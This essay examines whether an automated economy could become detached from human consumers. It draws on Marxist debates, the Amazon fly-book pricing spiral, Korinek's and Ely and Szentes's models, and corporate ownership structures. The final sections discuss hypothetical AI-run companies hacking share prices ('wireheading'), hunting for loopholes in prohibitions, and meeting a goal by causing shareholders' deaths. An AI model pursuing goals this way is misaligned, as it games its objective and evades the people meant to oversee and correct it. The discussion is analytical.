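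Luxemburg's deeper objection concerned motive. In Marx's table, the coal industry expands so that the iron industry can expand, which lets the machine industry expand, which lets the makers of consumer goods expand, who supply the growing number of coal, iron and machine workers. Luxemburg asked for whose sake all this happens. It can't be for the workers, because their wages are a cost to the capitalist, or for the capitalists' own enjoyment, because they accumulate only the part of their profit that they choose not to enjoy. They would be building machines in order to build more machines, which she called a "merry-go-round in thin air". She concluded that the capitalists must be selling the surplus to buyers outside the capitalist economy, such as peasants and colonies, and she built her theory of imperialism on this.

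Luxemburg's complaint that such an economy exists only on paper is fair as a description of Europe in 1913. But it does not show a mistake in Tugan-Baranovsky's arithmetic, which von Neumann's model later put on a much firmer basis. Her question about why anyone would run such an economy still stands, but it does not refute his claim that the economy could work.

Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, thought both of them were wrong. If coal and iron serve only to produce more coal and iron, he argued, then what the last worker does all day makes no economic difference. But if some of the coal and iron goes to railways, breweries and textile mills, the mills will sooner or later produce large amounts of cloth, and the whole chain of production will collapse if nobody buys it.

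The argument about the mills is strong because machines are made for particular jobs. A loom makes cloth, and its owner can't join a loop of miners and robot builders just by finding new customers. Most existing factories have the same limitation. The remark about the ceiling, though, is a judgment of the loop's worth, and Alexander would have agreed with it. Bukharin even conceded that a closed circle of coal and iron could never suffer a general glut, because too much iron would mean too little coal.

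Automation weakens another of his arguments, that the machines that replace workers need extra fuel, so the mines must hire more miners, who then buy bread and boots. This was a good reason in 1925 to dismiss the economy with a single worker, but if robots do the mining, nobody earns the extra wages.

Tugan-Baranovsky also pointed out that in every industrial country, the industries that made machines and materials were growing faster than those that made consumer goods. He took this as a sign that human consumption was becoming a side issue. Luxemburg answered that any economy that becomes more productive will show the same trend, including a socialist one run entirely for its people. She quoted the German Marxist Karl Kautsky to explain why. A peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen, but hundreds of enterprises now help make one shirt, including those that supply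 the rails and steam engines that carry the cotton to port. Firms trade with one another far more than before, but the shirt is still made for a person to wear.

### The argument from origins

Alexander believed that a loop could exist, but he doubted that one would ever get started. His reasoning has four premises:

1. At the beginning there are people and no companies.
2. The earliest companies can sell only to people.
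3. Every later company sells to people or to companies that already exist, so some chain of orders connects it to people.
4. Nobody wants a loop for its own sake, so nobody will pay to create one.

He concluded that a loop could form only by accident.

The chain of orders explains why a company was founded, but the company can outlast that reason. A steel company founded to supply car makers and a robot company founded to supply the mine both owe their existence to drivers. If the drivers lose their incomes and the car makers close, the two firms can go on trading with each other, and with the numbers used above they will grow faster than before. Nobody had to design this loop or pay for it, because it is what remains of an ordinary supply chain when the human customers are gone. Alexander could call that an accident, but it is a much more ordinary one than his argument suggests.

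The claim that nobody wants a loop is also doubtful. Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, observed that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but prefers to let the company build more data centres. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, added that people who never tire of accumulating will save more than others and so will own most of the wealth in the long run. Such people would pay to build a loop, though they may have a purpose in mind, such as exploring the universe, which the loop would serve very indirectly.

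Bukharin's attack on Tugan-Baranovsky contains a better defence of Alexander's conclusion. Tugan-Baranovsky accepted Böhm-Bawerk's theory that means of production get their value from the consumer goods they will become. On that view, coal that will never become a consumer good is worthless. Owners who want to live on their investments would then have no reason to keep money in a loop that never yields anything they can use. They would withdraw it, and the loop would stop unless others financed it.

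This defence works only while owners want to consume and can withdraw their money. Alexander's two companies have no such owners. Each follows a fixed rule about which prices to accept, and the rule keeps working whether or not the steel has any use.

He also described a slower way for people to drop out of the economy. A hundred layers of companies may stand between a raw-material producer and the nearest human customer. If the companies in each layer want something slightly different from what those in the layer below want, the hundredth layer could end up very far from what people want. For example, if each layer kept 99% of the previous layer's purpose, a little over a third would remain at the end. His example was a plan to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic.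 He couldn't say which human need this served.

Competition between suppliers works against this drift, though he did not discuss it. Each layer has to pay for what it gets, so a company that supplies the wrong thing loses orders to one that supplies the right thing. Errors should therefore build up mainly where buyers cannot judge what they are buying or have no other supplier.

### The $23 million book about flies

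Alexander cited two Amazon sellers as a real example of an accidental loop. In April 2011 Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two new copies were priced at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

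Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out the rules behind them. A seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense by itself. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes Eisen's explanation that profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin, as a shop charges $9.98 when its rival charges $10. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Lu) reproduces his guess that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to win the sale, and needed a higher price because it would then have had to buy the book from profnath.

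Together the two rules multiply the price by about 1.268 in every round:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Bordeebook's price took ten rounds to rise from $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. If the two sellers had started at $35, reaching that peak would have taken about 56 rounds. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath then noticed and cut its price. Profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's program responded by lowering its own to $134.97.

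The episode supports Alexander on one point, because two people who each wrote a reasonable rule produced a runaway process that neither wanted or, for some time, noticed. But only prices were rising, and a price can rise without using anything up. Nobody bought the book or printed another copy. A loop of steel and robots needs real steel every year, so two careless rules are not enough to keep it going. Profnath also had a good reason to end the process once it noticed, because it wanted to sell a book to a person.

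Programs in financial markets have traded with one another in loops. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-frequency trading programs exchanged more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, about half of all trading in that contract. They ended up holding only about 200 more than at the start, according to the American regulators' report. An automatic five-second pause at the exchange then halted the fall. This too was accidental trade, but the programs were passing the same contracts around and produced nothing.

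### Who will buy?

The first commenter on Alexander's essay could imagine machines replacing the managers and the investors, but not the consumer. This is an old objection to automation. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff asks what happens when no one can afford to buy what the robots produce.

The best-known recent version of this idea is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028 that the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and protect their profits with more layoffs and more AI. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the stock market has fallen 38% since October 2026.

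For a while the headline economic figures look excellent. Citrini calls this "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Its example is a cluster of chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 Manhattan office workers but doesn't replace their spending on things like meals and holidays.

The Dow Jones index fell 800 points on the Monday after the memo was published, and the memo may have contributed to the fall, according to Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. Economists were much less impressed than investors. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

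Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objected that Ghost GDP cannot exist, because every dollar of output is by definition someone's income. If chips in North Dakota do the work, their owners receive the money. They spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment. In Citrini's own scenario, the big cloud companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, which is a large source of demand. Albrecht also disputed the claim that the spiral has no brake, because when AI makes a service cheaper to produce, its price falls and people buy more of it.

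The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), arguing that AI companies can't earn billions from a flood of new goods unless prices are low enough for most people to buy them. Falling prices also make the money people already have worth more. Krugman agreed that the losers from AI would spend less, but expected lower prices to leave other people with more to spend. The one exception he saw was that losers who were deep in debt might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, though he knew of no evidence that the losers had such large debts. The economist Noah Smith added in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that if AI did crash the economy, governments would know how to respond.

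Albrecht's definition shows that "ghost" is the wrong word, but it doesn't rule out a slump, because output also equals income in a depression, when both are low. Whether a slump occurs depends on whether the owners' savings turn into investment. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas worked out what would have to go wrong for one to happen.

Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, starts by imagining an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. Total demand is then 200 items a day, although the machines could supply 10,000. The owners leave most of the machines idle, and the economy shrinks because of automation.

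He then puts numbers on a larger economy. Let B be the spending that people do regardless of their income, and m the part of each extra dollar of income that they spend, averaged over workers and owners. If firms produce only what consumers buy, output is

Y = B / (1 − m)

At first, 60% of income goes to workers, who spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and 40% goes to owners, who spend 20 cents. So m is 0.62, and with B at 38, output is 100. Then AI cuts the workers' share to 5%, and m drops to 0.235. Lower prices raise B, but only to 40, because people want a limited amount of anything. Output falls to about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

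This calculation leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, the owners' savings can fill the gap, but investment would have to exceed half of all output to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to bring that about, output falls to around 37. He considers this unlikely, because the owners would have to reach a point where they wanted nothing more and also refused to invest. In the interview, Patel found it hard to imagine a world with human-level AI in which nobody wanted to build another data centre. Fornaro and Wolf are more concerned, and argue that AI can weaken demand enough to push interest rates to zero, where a central bank has little room left to cut them.

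The economists' argument is stronger, since a collapse needs several unlikely things to happen together. But the investment that sustains output in Imas's calculation would not reassure anyone worried about Alexander's economy. If more than half of output goes into machines and workers receive 5% of income, most of the economy is building equipment for itself. Citrini feared that losing human customers would wreck the economy, while Alexander feared that the economy would do perfectly well without them.

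Albrecht also quotes another economist's remark that investment in AI makes sense only if someone will have the income to buy what the AI produces. This raises Luxemburg's question again, but as a reassurance. The reassurance holds if investors expect people to be the final buyers, but if they expect to sell to other machine builders, or to machines with wants of their own, production can continue without benefiting most people.

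### Data centres and circular finance

The boom in AI data centres can look like the start of such a loop. Technology companies buy chips to run AI, and they use the AI to write software and design better chips. Some of the money also returns to the company that spent it. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it all on the chip maker's chips, the chip maker gets its cash back, reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of the developer.

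A circle of money is different from a closed production loop, though, because a closed loop would involve no paid human work. In the example, the $10 billion comes back, but the chip maker has had to pay engineers, and its suppliers have had to pay builders and technicians. According to Trammell, only about half of the value of American computers and electronics goes to the owners of capital across the whole supply chain, and the rest is pay for human work. In that sense, he said, nothing has yet been completely automated. He expects capital's share to reach 100% for some goods eventually, but a closed loop would require that for every good in it.

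The companies in the circle also depend on customers outside it. They borrow because they expect households and ordinary businesses to pay for AI. The steel and robot companies, by contrast, could grow faster without any human customers. If the customers for AI stayed away, the data-centre companies would still owe money to their bondholders, builders and power suppliers, and the chip maker could not keep them going for long by buying their shares.

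## Machines in the place of the consumer

A family that buys a car does three jobs for the economy. It pays, which covers the car maker's costs. It wants the car for its own use, so the chain of orders that began with iron ore ends with the family. It also picks one model over another, which gives manufacturers a measure of success. Machines could take over some of these jobs more easily than others.

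### Paying, wanting and choosing

Paying is the easiest of the consumer's roles for a machine to take over. A program can already hold cryptocurrency and send it to a supplier. *The Robot Economy* (2018) describes robots that make digital contracts and buy from people and from one another, though it found that this side of a robot economy had hardly developed. A machine also needs an income, because even a robot that can build a copy of itself has to buy the steel. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats technological self-replication and financial self-sustenance as distinct features of a machine economy.

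Wanting is harder to define. The first commenter on Alexander's essay at Slate Star Codex granted that an AI running an Amazon warehouse would desire more worker robots, batteries and lubricating oil. But it would want them in order to ship parcels, which makes them intermediate goods. To take the family's place, a machine has to want something for a purpose other than a later sale. It doesn't need feelings for this. A program that buys proofs of theorems whenever it has money, and never resells them, creates the same demand for proofs as a rich and enthusiastic mathematician.

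*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes judging AI that runs a fully automated economy by how well it provides what people want, as indicated by their purchases. The paper draws on the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that a certain kind of central planning is essentially equivalent to a market of profit-seeking firms. Both require a value for each final product, which human buyers determine in this proposal. The same methods would work equally well if mining robots were valued most. Purchases are an imperfect standard even when all the buyers are human, because they give no weight to the wants of people without money.

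### Pohl, Dick and Stross

In Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (1954, reprinted in *The Best of Frederik Pohl*), robots with almost free energy make far more goods than anyone wants, and the government forces people to consume them. The poor live in mansions and struggle through their rations of steak and clothes, while the rich may live simply. *Rent Seeking in Science Fiction* (2025) points out that in a market, such a glut would lower prices and bankrupt producers until supply matched demand. In the story, a National Ration Board instead sets consumption quotas to keep the factories busy. People still use every product, but to meet quotas rather than because they want the goods.

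The hero, an engineer named Morey Fry, secretly sets his household robots to use up his quota. When he confesses, he learns that the Board is delighted and plans to install robot consumers all over the country. Officials show him a room of robots wearing out a shipment of shoes. They call the system "a closed cycle" because they can recover the metal from a worn-out car and lose only some power and labour, which are plentiful. Fry asks what the robots get out of it. If the aim is just to use things up, he says, wear-and-tear machines would do. He had given his own robots "satisfaction circuits", and he demonstrates the circuits in a hat factory, where the robots end the day squabbling over the hats they have made.

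In Ansible's review of Pohl's later collection *Midas World*, the critic David Langford found this ending implausible even on the story's own terms, since nobody explains why the Board had not thought of it before. A more serious problem is that Fry's circuits are adjustable. A factory normally makes hats because somebody wants them, but here an engineer can increase the robots' desire for hats to match however many the factory has made, so their demand doesn't show whether it should have made any. Pohl's sequels from the 1980s explore the robots' wants further. The robots gain the vote, and in the last story the residents of an all-robot apartment block drive out a human couple.

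Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) takes place five years after a world war, during which people built a network of automatic factories to keep supplies coming. The survivors now want to run their own industry. Three of them destroy a delivery, but the truck radios the factory and unloads an identical one. They then pretend to be disgusted by the milk and receive a complaint checklist. Since no complaint about milk will stop the factory, they write in the blank space that the product is "thoroughly pizzled". This nonsense brings a humanoid machine to collect information, but the machine can't think in concepts, and they can't persuade it to shut the network down.

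In Dick's story, a wartime order that nobody can cancel has replaced human demand. The factories respond to complaints, but they judge their success by the quality of the milk and ignore whether anybody wants it. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)* (2018) finds it plausible that factories this stupid would ignore a collapse in the number of people who need their goods. The men trick neighbouring factories into fighting over scarce materials. In the ruins of one, they discover that it has been sending out metal seeds that grow into miniature factories. Until then the network has at least delivered its goods to people, but the seeds let it spread even if nobody is left to supply.

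The machines in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) have wants of their own. A reader's comment on Slate Star Codex describes them as AIs that descend from trading systems, act like superintelligent corporate raiders, and drive humanity from the inner solar system "by being too good at economics". Their system, Economics 2.0, replaces money with an elaborate model of what each participant wants and values. Ordinary humans can't take part in it, and many end up as refugees around Saturn. Although Economics 2.0 is bad for people, it is a poor example of a pointless economy, because it serves posthuman demand and may match goods to wants better than money does.

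### A charity that wants mathematics

Alexander's own example of a machine with wants is an automated charity with a fixed preference for mathematical research. He supposed that it might account for 0.1% of the basic preferences that guide the economy, and human preferences for the other 99.9%. He argued that such agents would be only as powerful as their share of the money supply, so most of the economy would still serve people "unless something went wrong".

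But that share can grow even if nothing goes wrong in the ordinary sense. Suppose the charity starts with a thousandth of all wealth and everyone, including the charity, earns a 5% return each year. People spend three fifths of their return, so their wealth grows by 2% a year, while the charity reinvests everything. The charity would own 1% of all wealth after about 80 years, 10% after about 160 and half after about 240. In a faster economy, where returns were 30% and people spent a third of them, the charity would own half after about 86 years.

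However, a charity that reinvests everything for two centuries funds no mathematics in that time. It would make the same investments as the owners who want a city in fifty years, so its interest in mathematics would have no effect. If it instead spent its income on mathematicians every year, it would stay small. Alexander's rule about money is correct at any given moment, but over time a machine's influence depends more on how much it saves than on its goals.

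The British Parliament confronted a similar problem of compound growth after Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797. His will left most of his fortune of around £600,000 to accumulate until every male descendant alive at his death had died. Critics calculated that the fund could grow large enough to endanger the country's finances, and in 1800 Parliament limited how long future wills could let income accumulate. The law did not apply to Thellusson's own fund, but lawsuits and poor management consumed the growth, and his heirs in the 1850s received little more than he had left. A machine might manage the money better, but it would still depend on a government's willingness to let the fund grow.

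### Korinek's model

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, drops the assumption that only people consume. In economics textbooks, people supply labour and absorb consumption, while machines supply capital services and absorb investment. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek 2019) instead describes both as supplying work and absorbing resources to maintain themselves, improve or multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", he says in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "but the basic economic function is the same."

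The simplest version of the model, in Korinek (2018), *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, has one product and one resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Output is

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where T is the amount of land, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. The exponent α is the share of output that goes to landowners as rent. Each population grows if its members absorb more than they need for subsistence and shrinks if they absorb less, as Thomas Malthus argued about people in 1798. People and machines can do the same work, and everything they produce goes to one or the other.

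A numerical example shows how much depends on who owns the land. Suppose α is one half and the land supports a million people without machines. An extra worker on the same land then adds only half as much as the average worker produces, so machines are worth having only if they do more than twice as much work as a person for the same upkeep. In this example, they do four times as much.

- **People own everything.** Output doubles, and the land supports about 1.33 million people. But a person's work now earns only a quarter of what that person needs to live, and the rest comes from rent.
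- **Machines own the land.** They spend the rent on more machines until output is four times the original. A person's work then earns an eighth of subsistence, and nobody can live on it.

Korinek concluded from cases like these that machines that are productive enough can support more people than the land alone could, as long as people keep the proceeds. He also concluded that, at the other extreme, an economy can function well with machines producing solely for machines. He called it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods". In *Preparing for the Non-Existent Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2023) list the need for human demand among the common objections to the idea that human workers could become redundant, and cite investment as a counterargument.

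He also worked out that in the long run, with many products and machines that keep becoming more productive, human wages and the human population both fall towards zero. People survive only in three cases: machines never gain property rights, so humans keep everything; the resources needed for human goods are useless to machines; or machines need something that only human labour can help produce. Korinek's slides cite the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison of human workers to the horses that tractors replaced. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early twentieth century and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses met none of the three conditions, and they owned no land, so they could not live on rent when their work lost its value.

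In the one-product example, people who keep some land do much better than horses. If they own a tenth of the land, that tenth supports about 220,000 people. If machines then need only a twenty-fifth as much upkeep for the same work, rents rise so much that the same tenth supports about 4.8 million people, even though they receive only 5% of output. The human population can therefore be large and growing while its share of output is small, and people disappear from this example only if they also lose their land.

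Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists ways machines could gain command over resources. They might start out with some, or accumulate them through higher productivity or greater patience, as the mathematics charity does. They might also outwit people or use force. As remedies, he proposes regular subsistence incomes for people, property rights reserved for humans, and deliberate steering of technology.

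He tried to measure how much of the American economy machines already absorb. Using figures for the second quarter of 2018, he counted consumption (68% of gross domestic product) as absorbed by humans, investment (18%) as absorbed by machines, and government spending (17%) as shared. These figures add up to more than 100% because of imports. He thought they greatly understated the machines' part, because most of what machines use counts as intermediate spending. But private investment in the national accounts also includes new houses, which serve people directly, and factories and server farms, most of which serve people indirectly.

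### Machines that favour more machines

In Korinek's model, machines need property before they can displace people. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own every firm and all the electricity but still end up with nothing to consume. Software in each firm divides output between consumer goods and new machines. In an efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement and the rest of its output goes to people. The new machine carries a copy of the software, sometimes with a small error.

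If an error leads a machine to make 1.01 replacements instead of one, its owner has no reason to object, because the extra hardware sells for as much as the consumer goods the machine would otherwise have made. If nobody notices the fault, machines of this kind grow from a millionth of the stock to half of it in about 1,400 generations. Another error can then raise the figure to 1.02, and so on.

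Ely and Szentes proved that the market can stop this only if buyers can see exactly what each machine's software does. Faulty machines then sell for less, firms use fewer of them, and the fault dies out. But if buyers have to judge by imperfect signs of performance, the smallest faults are too hard to detect. As a fault gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks faster than the reproductive advantage, so a small enough fault always spreads. In the model's only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

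This is another way for a closed loop to form without anybody wanting one. But the result depends on what the model leaves out. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), discussing an earlier draft, suggested that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing, and that people could use a richer set of contracts to control them. Owners who saw consumer goods becoming scarce could also inspect the software or copy it again from a clean original. The proof does not establish how quickly the faults would spread, and owners would have 1,400 generations in which to notice them.

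### Economium

Alexander also described an economy that keeps serving people but grows absurdly large for them. He imagined a shockwave of "economium", matter arranged to maximise shareholder returns, spreading across the galaxy at the speed of light while the human population stayed at a few billion. He compared the result to businesses that fetch water from particular glaciers for the super-rich, except that the glaciers would be on Pluto.

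If output doubles every year for 30 years, it grows by a factor of 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. With a constant population, output per person would then equal about an eighth of everything the world produces today. Such growth could not happen on Earth with anything like present technology. At today's energy use per unit of output, the economy would need more than 100,000 times the sunlight that reaches the planet.

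Expansion through space would not sustain the doubling either. The volume of a sphere whose edge moves at the speed of light grows with the cube of time, so resources spread evenly through it would increase by about 3% a year after a century and 1% a year after three centuries. A human population growing by 1% a year could then keep pace. The extreme ratio of output to consumers therefore depends on both a burst of very fast growth and Alexander's assumption that the number of people stays the same.

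Such an economy is detached from people, rather than merely wasteful, if it would not change when people changed their minds about what they wanted. If fashion moved from Pluto's ice to Neptune's and the ships changed course, the economy would still be responding to human wants, however silly. Dick's factories don't respond in this way, even though they deliver every carton of milk to a human settlement. The ratio of output to consumers can't show whether an economy is detached or only wasteful.

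However, an economy can detach from human consumers more easily when it is very large. If each person consumed a thousand times as much after those 30 years as today, all human consumption would be roughly a millionth of output, and almost everything else would be investment. A typical firm would lose almost nothing by serving its human customers badly, or even by losing them all, so people could influence most of the economy only as its owners. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that demand in such an economy would consist of firms' investment, and that competition would probably make any continued payment of profits to humans unstable.

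## Owners, and whether owning means controlling

People can still be rich as owners of an economy even if they buy only a tiny part of what it makes. Alexander raised this objection to his own story on Slate Star Codex, calling people the "stockholders of last resort". Somebody had to put money into the first company, he reasoned, and at that time only people had any. If that company later buys shares in a second, which buys shares in a third, the profits flow back to the original investors.

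The argument starts from the fact that people existed before companies. It adds that, legally, whoever pays for a company's shares owns the company, and that when one company owns another, the first company's shareholders indirectly own both. If all this is right, every chain of ownership ends with a person, and the profits reach people. Alexander took the argument no further. To show that a machine economy would also serve people's wishes, it would have to show that owners can make a company do what they want.

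Several readers who commented on the essay thought owners could control such an economy. One, onyomi, wrote that only people can own money, so anyone who found their investment program stuck in a loop of steel and robots would put it to better use. Another compared a loop that had lost its owners to an abandoned gold mine that was still producing gold, and expected rival companies to race to seize it. A third commenter, Psmith, doubted that seizing it would be easy, since machines that could route trucks around floods and keep thieves away from the copper wire could probably resist.

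A commenter named Simon made the objection in economic terms and referred readers to David Friedman's textbook *Price Theory*. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving as profit, which benefits its owners, or cut its price, which benefits its customers. Simon argued that since each such step makes people richer in total, no series of steps can make them poorer. The argument works as long as the owners and customers are people, but in Alexander's story they no longer are. Once a machine fund owns the battery maker and a machine buys the batteries, the saving may go to no person. The total can also rise while some people lose. Simon treated the possibility that human work might become unnecessary as a separate worry.

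In Hanson's *Age of Em*, people remain as owners. Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex describes them as "incomprehensibly wealthy patrons" of the machines. He predicted that companies would edit the ems, the copied brains that do the work, until they never thought about anything except the task in front of them, and he saw almost no difference between that and an ascended economy. Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias did not address ownership, but argued that the traits Alexander expected to vanish are useful at work. He said that breaks raise output, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and friendship help people build alliances. If Hanson is right, even workers selected purely for profit would keep many human wants. His argument is somewhat reassuring about copied brains, but offers very little reassurance about the economy in Alexander's essay, because its workers were never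 human.

### Companies that belong to nobody

John Schilling, another commenter, asked which human beings own Harvard, the Girl Scouts or the Catholic Church. No one does, because a nonprofit has directors but no shareholders. It can still sell goods at a profit, as the Girl Scouts do with cookies, and hold shares in ordinary companies. Some very large businesses already have such an owner. A company called Ingka owns most IKEA stores, and Ingka is owned by a Dutch foundation that has a charter but no owner.

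Alexander's claim is therefore wrong about the law, although people still sit on the foundation's board. Schilling imagined two ways they might stop making the decisions. A dying billionaire who distrusts his children could leave his foundation to an algorithm, or the directors could get used to approving whatever the software recommends.

Companies can also own each other. A commenter called gathaung described two friends, Alice and Bob, who each run a company. Each company holds 51% of the other, and outside investors hold the remaining 49% of both. Alice votes her company's shares to keep Bob in his job, and Bob does the same for her. Suppose that each business earns $100 million a year by itself and pays out everything it receives. The total income T of each company, in millions, is then

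T = 100 + 0.51 × T

which gives about 204. The outside investors get 49% of that from each company, or $100 million. They collect every dollar that the two businesses earn, and they can't dismiss either manager.

If each company owned all of the other, the equation would become T = 100 + T, which has no solution. The money would accumulate in the two companies, and nobody outside them would have a claim on it.

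Delaware law, which governs most large American companies because they are registered there, blocks Alice and Bob's scheme. If one company holds a majority of another, the second cannot vote any shares it holds in the first. A bigger ring could still get around the rule. If twelve companies each own 5% of each of the other eleven, together they hold 55% of every company in the ring, but none has a majority of any other. South Korea's business families used rings of shareholdings for decades to run huge groups with little of their own money, until a 2014 law banned new rings. The families took power from the other shareholders, which is evidence that owners can lose control, but not that people in general can.

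An anonymous commenter proposed that an automated company would save on dividends by buying all its own shares. But another reader, Leonard, pointed out that in the United States, shares a company holds in itself carry no votes and receive no dividends. Each share it buys also makes every remaining share a larger part of the company. If it bought 999 of its 1,000 shares, whoever held the last one would own the whole company.

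A reader called Artir expected machine-owned companies to outcompete others simply by reinvesting the profits that those others pay out to human shareholders. But human shareholders can leave their profits in a company too. Berkshire Hathaway paid only one dividend under Warren Buffett, in 1967, and its shareholders became rich as its share price rose.

### Drift through layers

Even if a chain of companies ends with a person, that person's aims may be lost as they pass from one company to the next. If each of a hundred layers keeps 99% of the previous layer's aim, and the errors multiply, about 37% is left at the end.

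Alexander called the misfit between layers "skew", and each company's aim can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows can measure their agreement, which is about 99% for arrows 8 degrees apart. If each of the hundred companies turns its arrow 8 degrees from its neighbor's in a random direction, average agreement with the original arrow is again 37%. But the companies might all turn the same way, perhaps because each prefers results that are easy to measure. The arrow would then be nearly at right angles to the original after 11 layers and point almost backwards after 22. If every company checks its aim against the person at the end of the chain rather than its neighbor, agreement stays at 99% however many layers there are.

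Correction along the way changes the result just as much. Suppose that each layer adds an error of one percentage point, but its customers make it remove half of the error it inherited. The error in layer n is then

e(n) = 1 + 0.5 × e(n − 1)

which climbs towards 2 points and stays there, even after a thousand layers.

Competition provides some of this correction, because a company that supplies the wrong thing loses orders and may go bankrupt. But competition corrects only the errors that cost a company money. A steel mill can poison a river for years without losing customers or money, unless a court makes it pay.

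Customers can also take decades to react, as fund fees show. A saver who earns 7% a year for forty years and pays a fund 1% of the money each year ends up with 31% less than one who pays nothing. According to the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, the average fee of American stock funds fell from 1.04% in 1996 to 0.40% in 2024, largely because savers moved to cheap index funds, which buy every share on a list.

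The cheap funds also weakened the owners because, as one of Alexander's commenters noted, people who own companies through an index fund have no say in how those companies are run. The fund manager usually casts their votes. In January 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would drop its outside advisers on shareholder votes and use its own AI tool to help with votes at American companies. Human savers still own the shares, and people at the bank remain responsible for the votes, but software now helps decide how to cast them.

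Governments can correct drift as well. Alexander had wondered whose needs a trading platform in the middle of the Atlantic could serve. A reader answered with a series of essays by Chris Stucchio, who proposed letting shares trade in fractions of a penny. When traders can't offer a slightly better price, they compete to be first, so finer prices would make a tiny speed advantage worth much less.

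### Shareholder value without shareholders

A company could also follow its owners' instructions exactly and still be a disaster for them. Finance textbooks value a share by the dividends it will pay:

P = D / (r − g)

where P is the price, D is next year's dividend, r is the return investors require and g is the rate at which the dividend grows. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the shareholder is alive. Alexander wrote that a company with the goal of maximizing shareholder value might destroy South America for a profit, along with many of its shareholders. He thought it might even destroy humanity if other machine companies would take over as investors. That condition matters, because a share that nobody wants to buy has no market price.

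Alexander also suggested that such companies might hack the stock exchange, set their own share prices to infinity and then do nothing else. He called this "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires. He asked for credit as the first to predict it. A reader replied that Enron had already done it.

Maximizing shareholder value is only one possible goal for a company. Another commenter, tanadrin, pointed out that corporations have existed for about four centuries, but the doctrine that they must pursue this goal is only a few decades old. Most American states explicitly let directors consider people other than investors. A programmer could give a machine company this broader duty, but would first have to define it.

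Alexander wrote that an ascended economy would turn the political problem of regulating corporations into the scientific problem of Friendly AI. Companies already have a simple goal, making money. The public wants them to do so without using slave labor, wrecking the environment or paying for biased science, which is a much harder goal to state. Governments deal with the difference by adding prohibitions, and companies look for ways around them or win over the regulators.

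Human managers understand what a rule is for, even when they ignore it. A contract for a tonne of steel to be delivered on Friday may not cover what happens if the mill floods or the steel arrives rusted through. Economists call such a contract incomplete, and nearly all contracts are. People fill the gaps from a shared understanding of what both sides must have meant, and a judge does the same if they disagree. An ascended corporation would have only as much of this understanding as its programmers had managed to give it, so anyone who wanted to regulate it would first have to solve the alignment problem.

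Alexander argued that more prohibitions would not be enough, because companies would look for loopholes. If a company wants to pave over the Amazon and Brazil forbids it, the company still has its goal, and the law is now an obstacle. Alexander compared this to a battle of wits with a superintelligence over whether it can find a gap in the rules, and concluded that a sufficiently intelligent machine always will. He noted that Bostrom also distrusted giving an AI a goal and then a list of things it must not do.

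One commenter, Mengsk, tried to write a safer goal but noticed a flaw in it. The company would only have to keep its value above a certain sum for each living human shareholder, so it would have no reason to grow without limit. If the sum is $1 million, a company with 1,000 shareholders and a value of $900 million could meet its target by earning another $100 million or by arranging for 100 of its shareholders to die.

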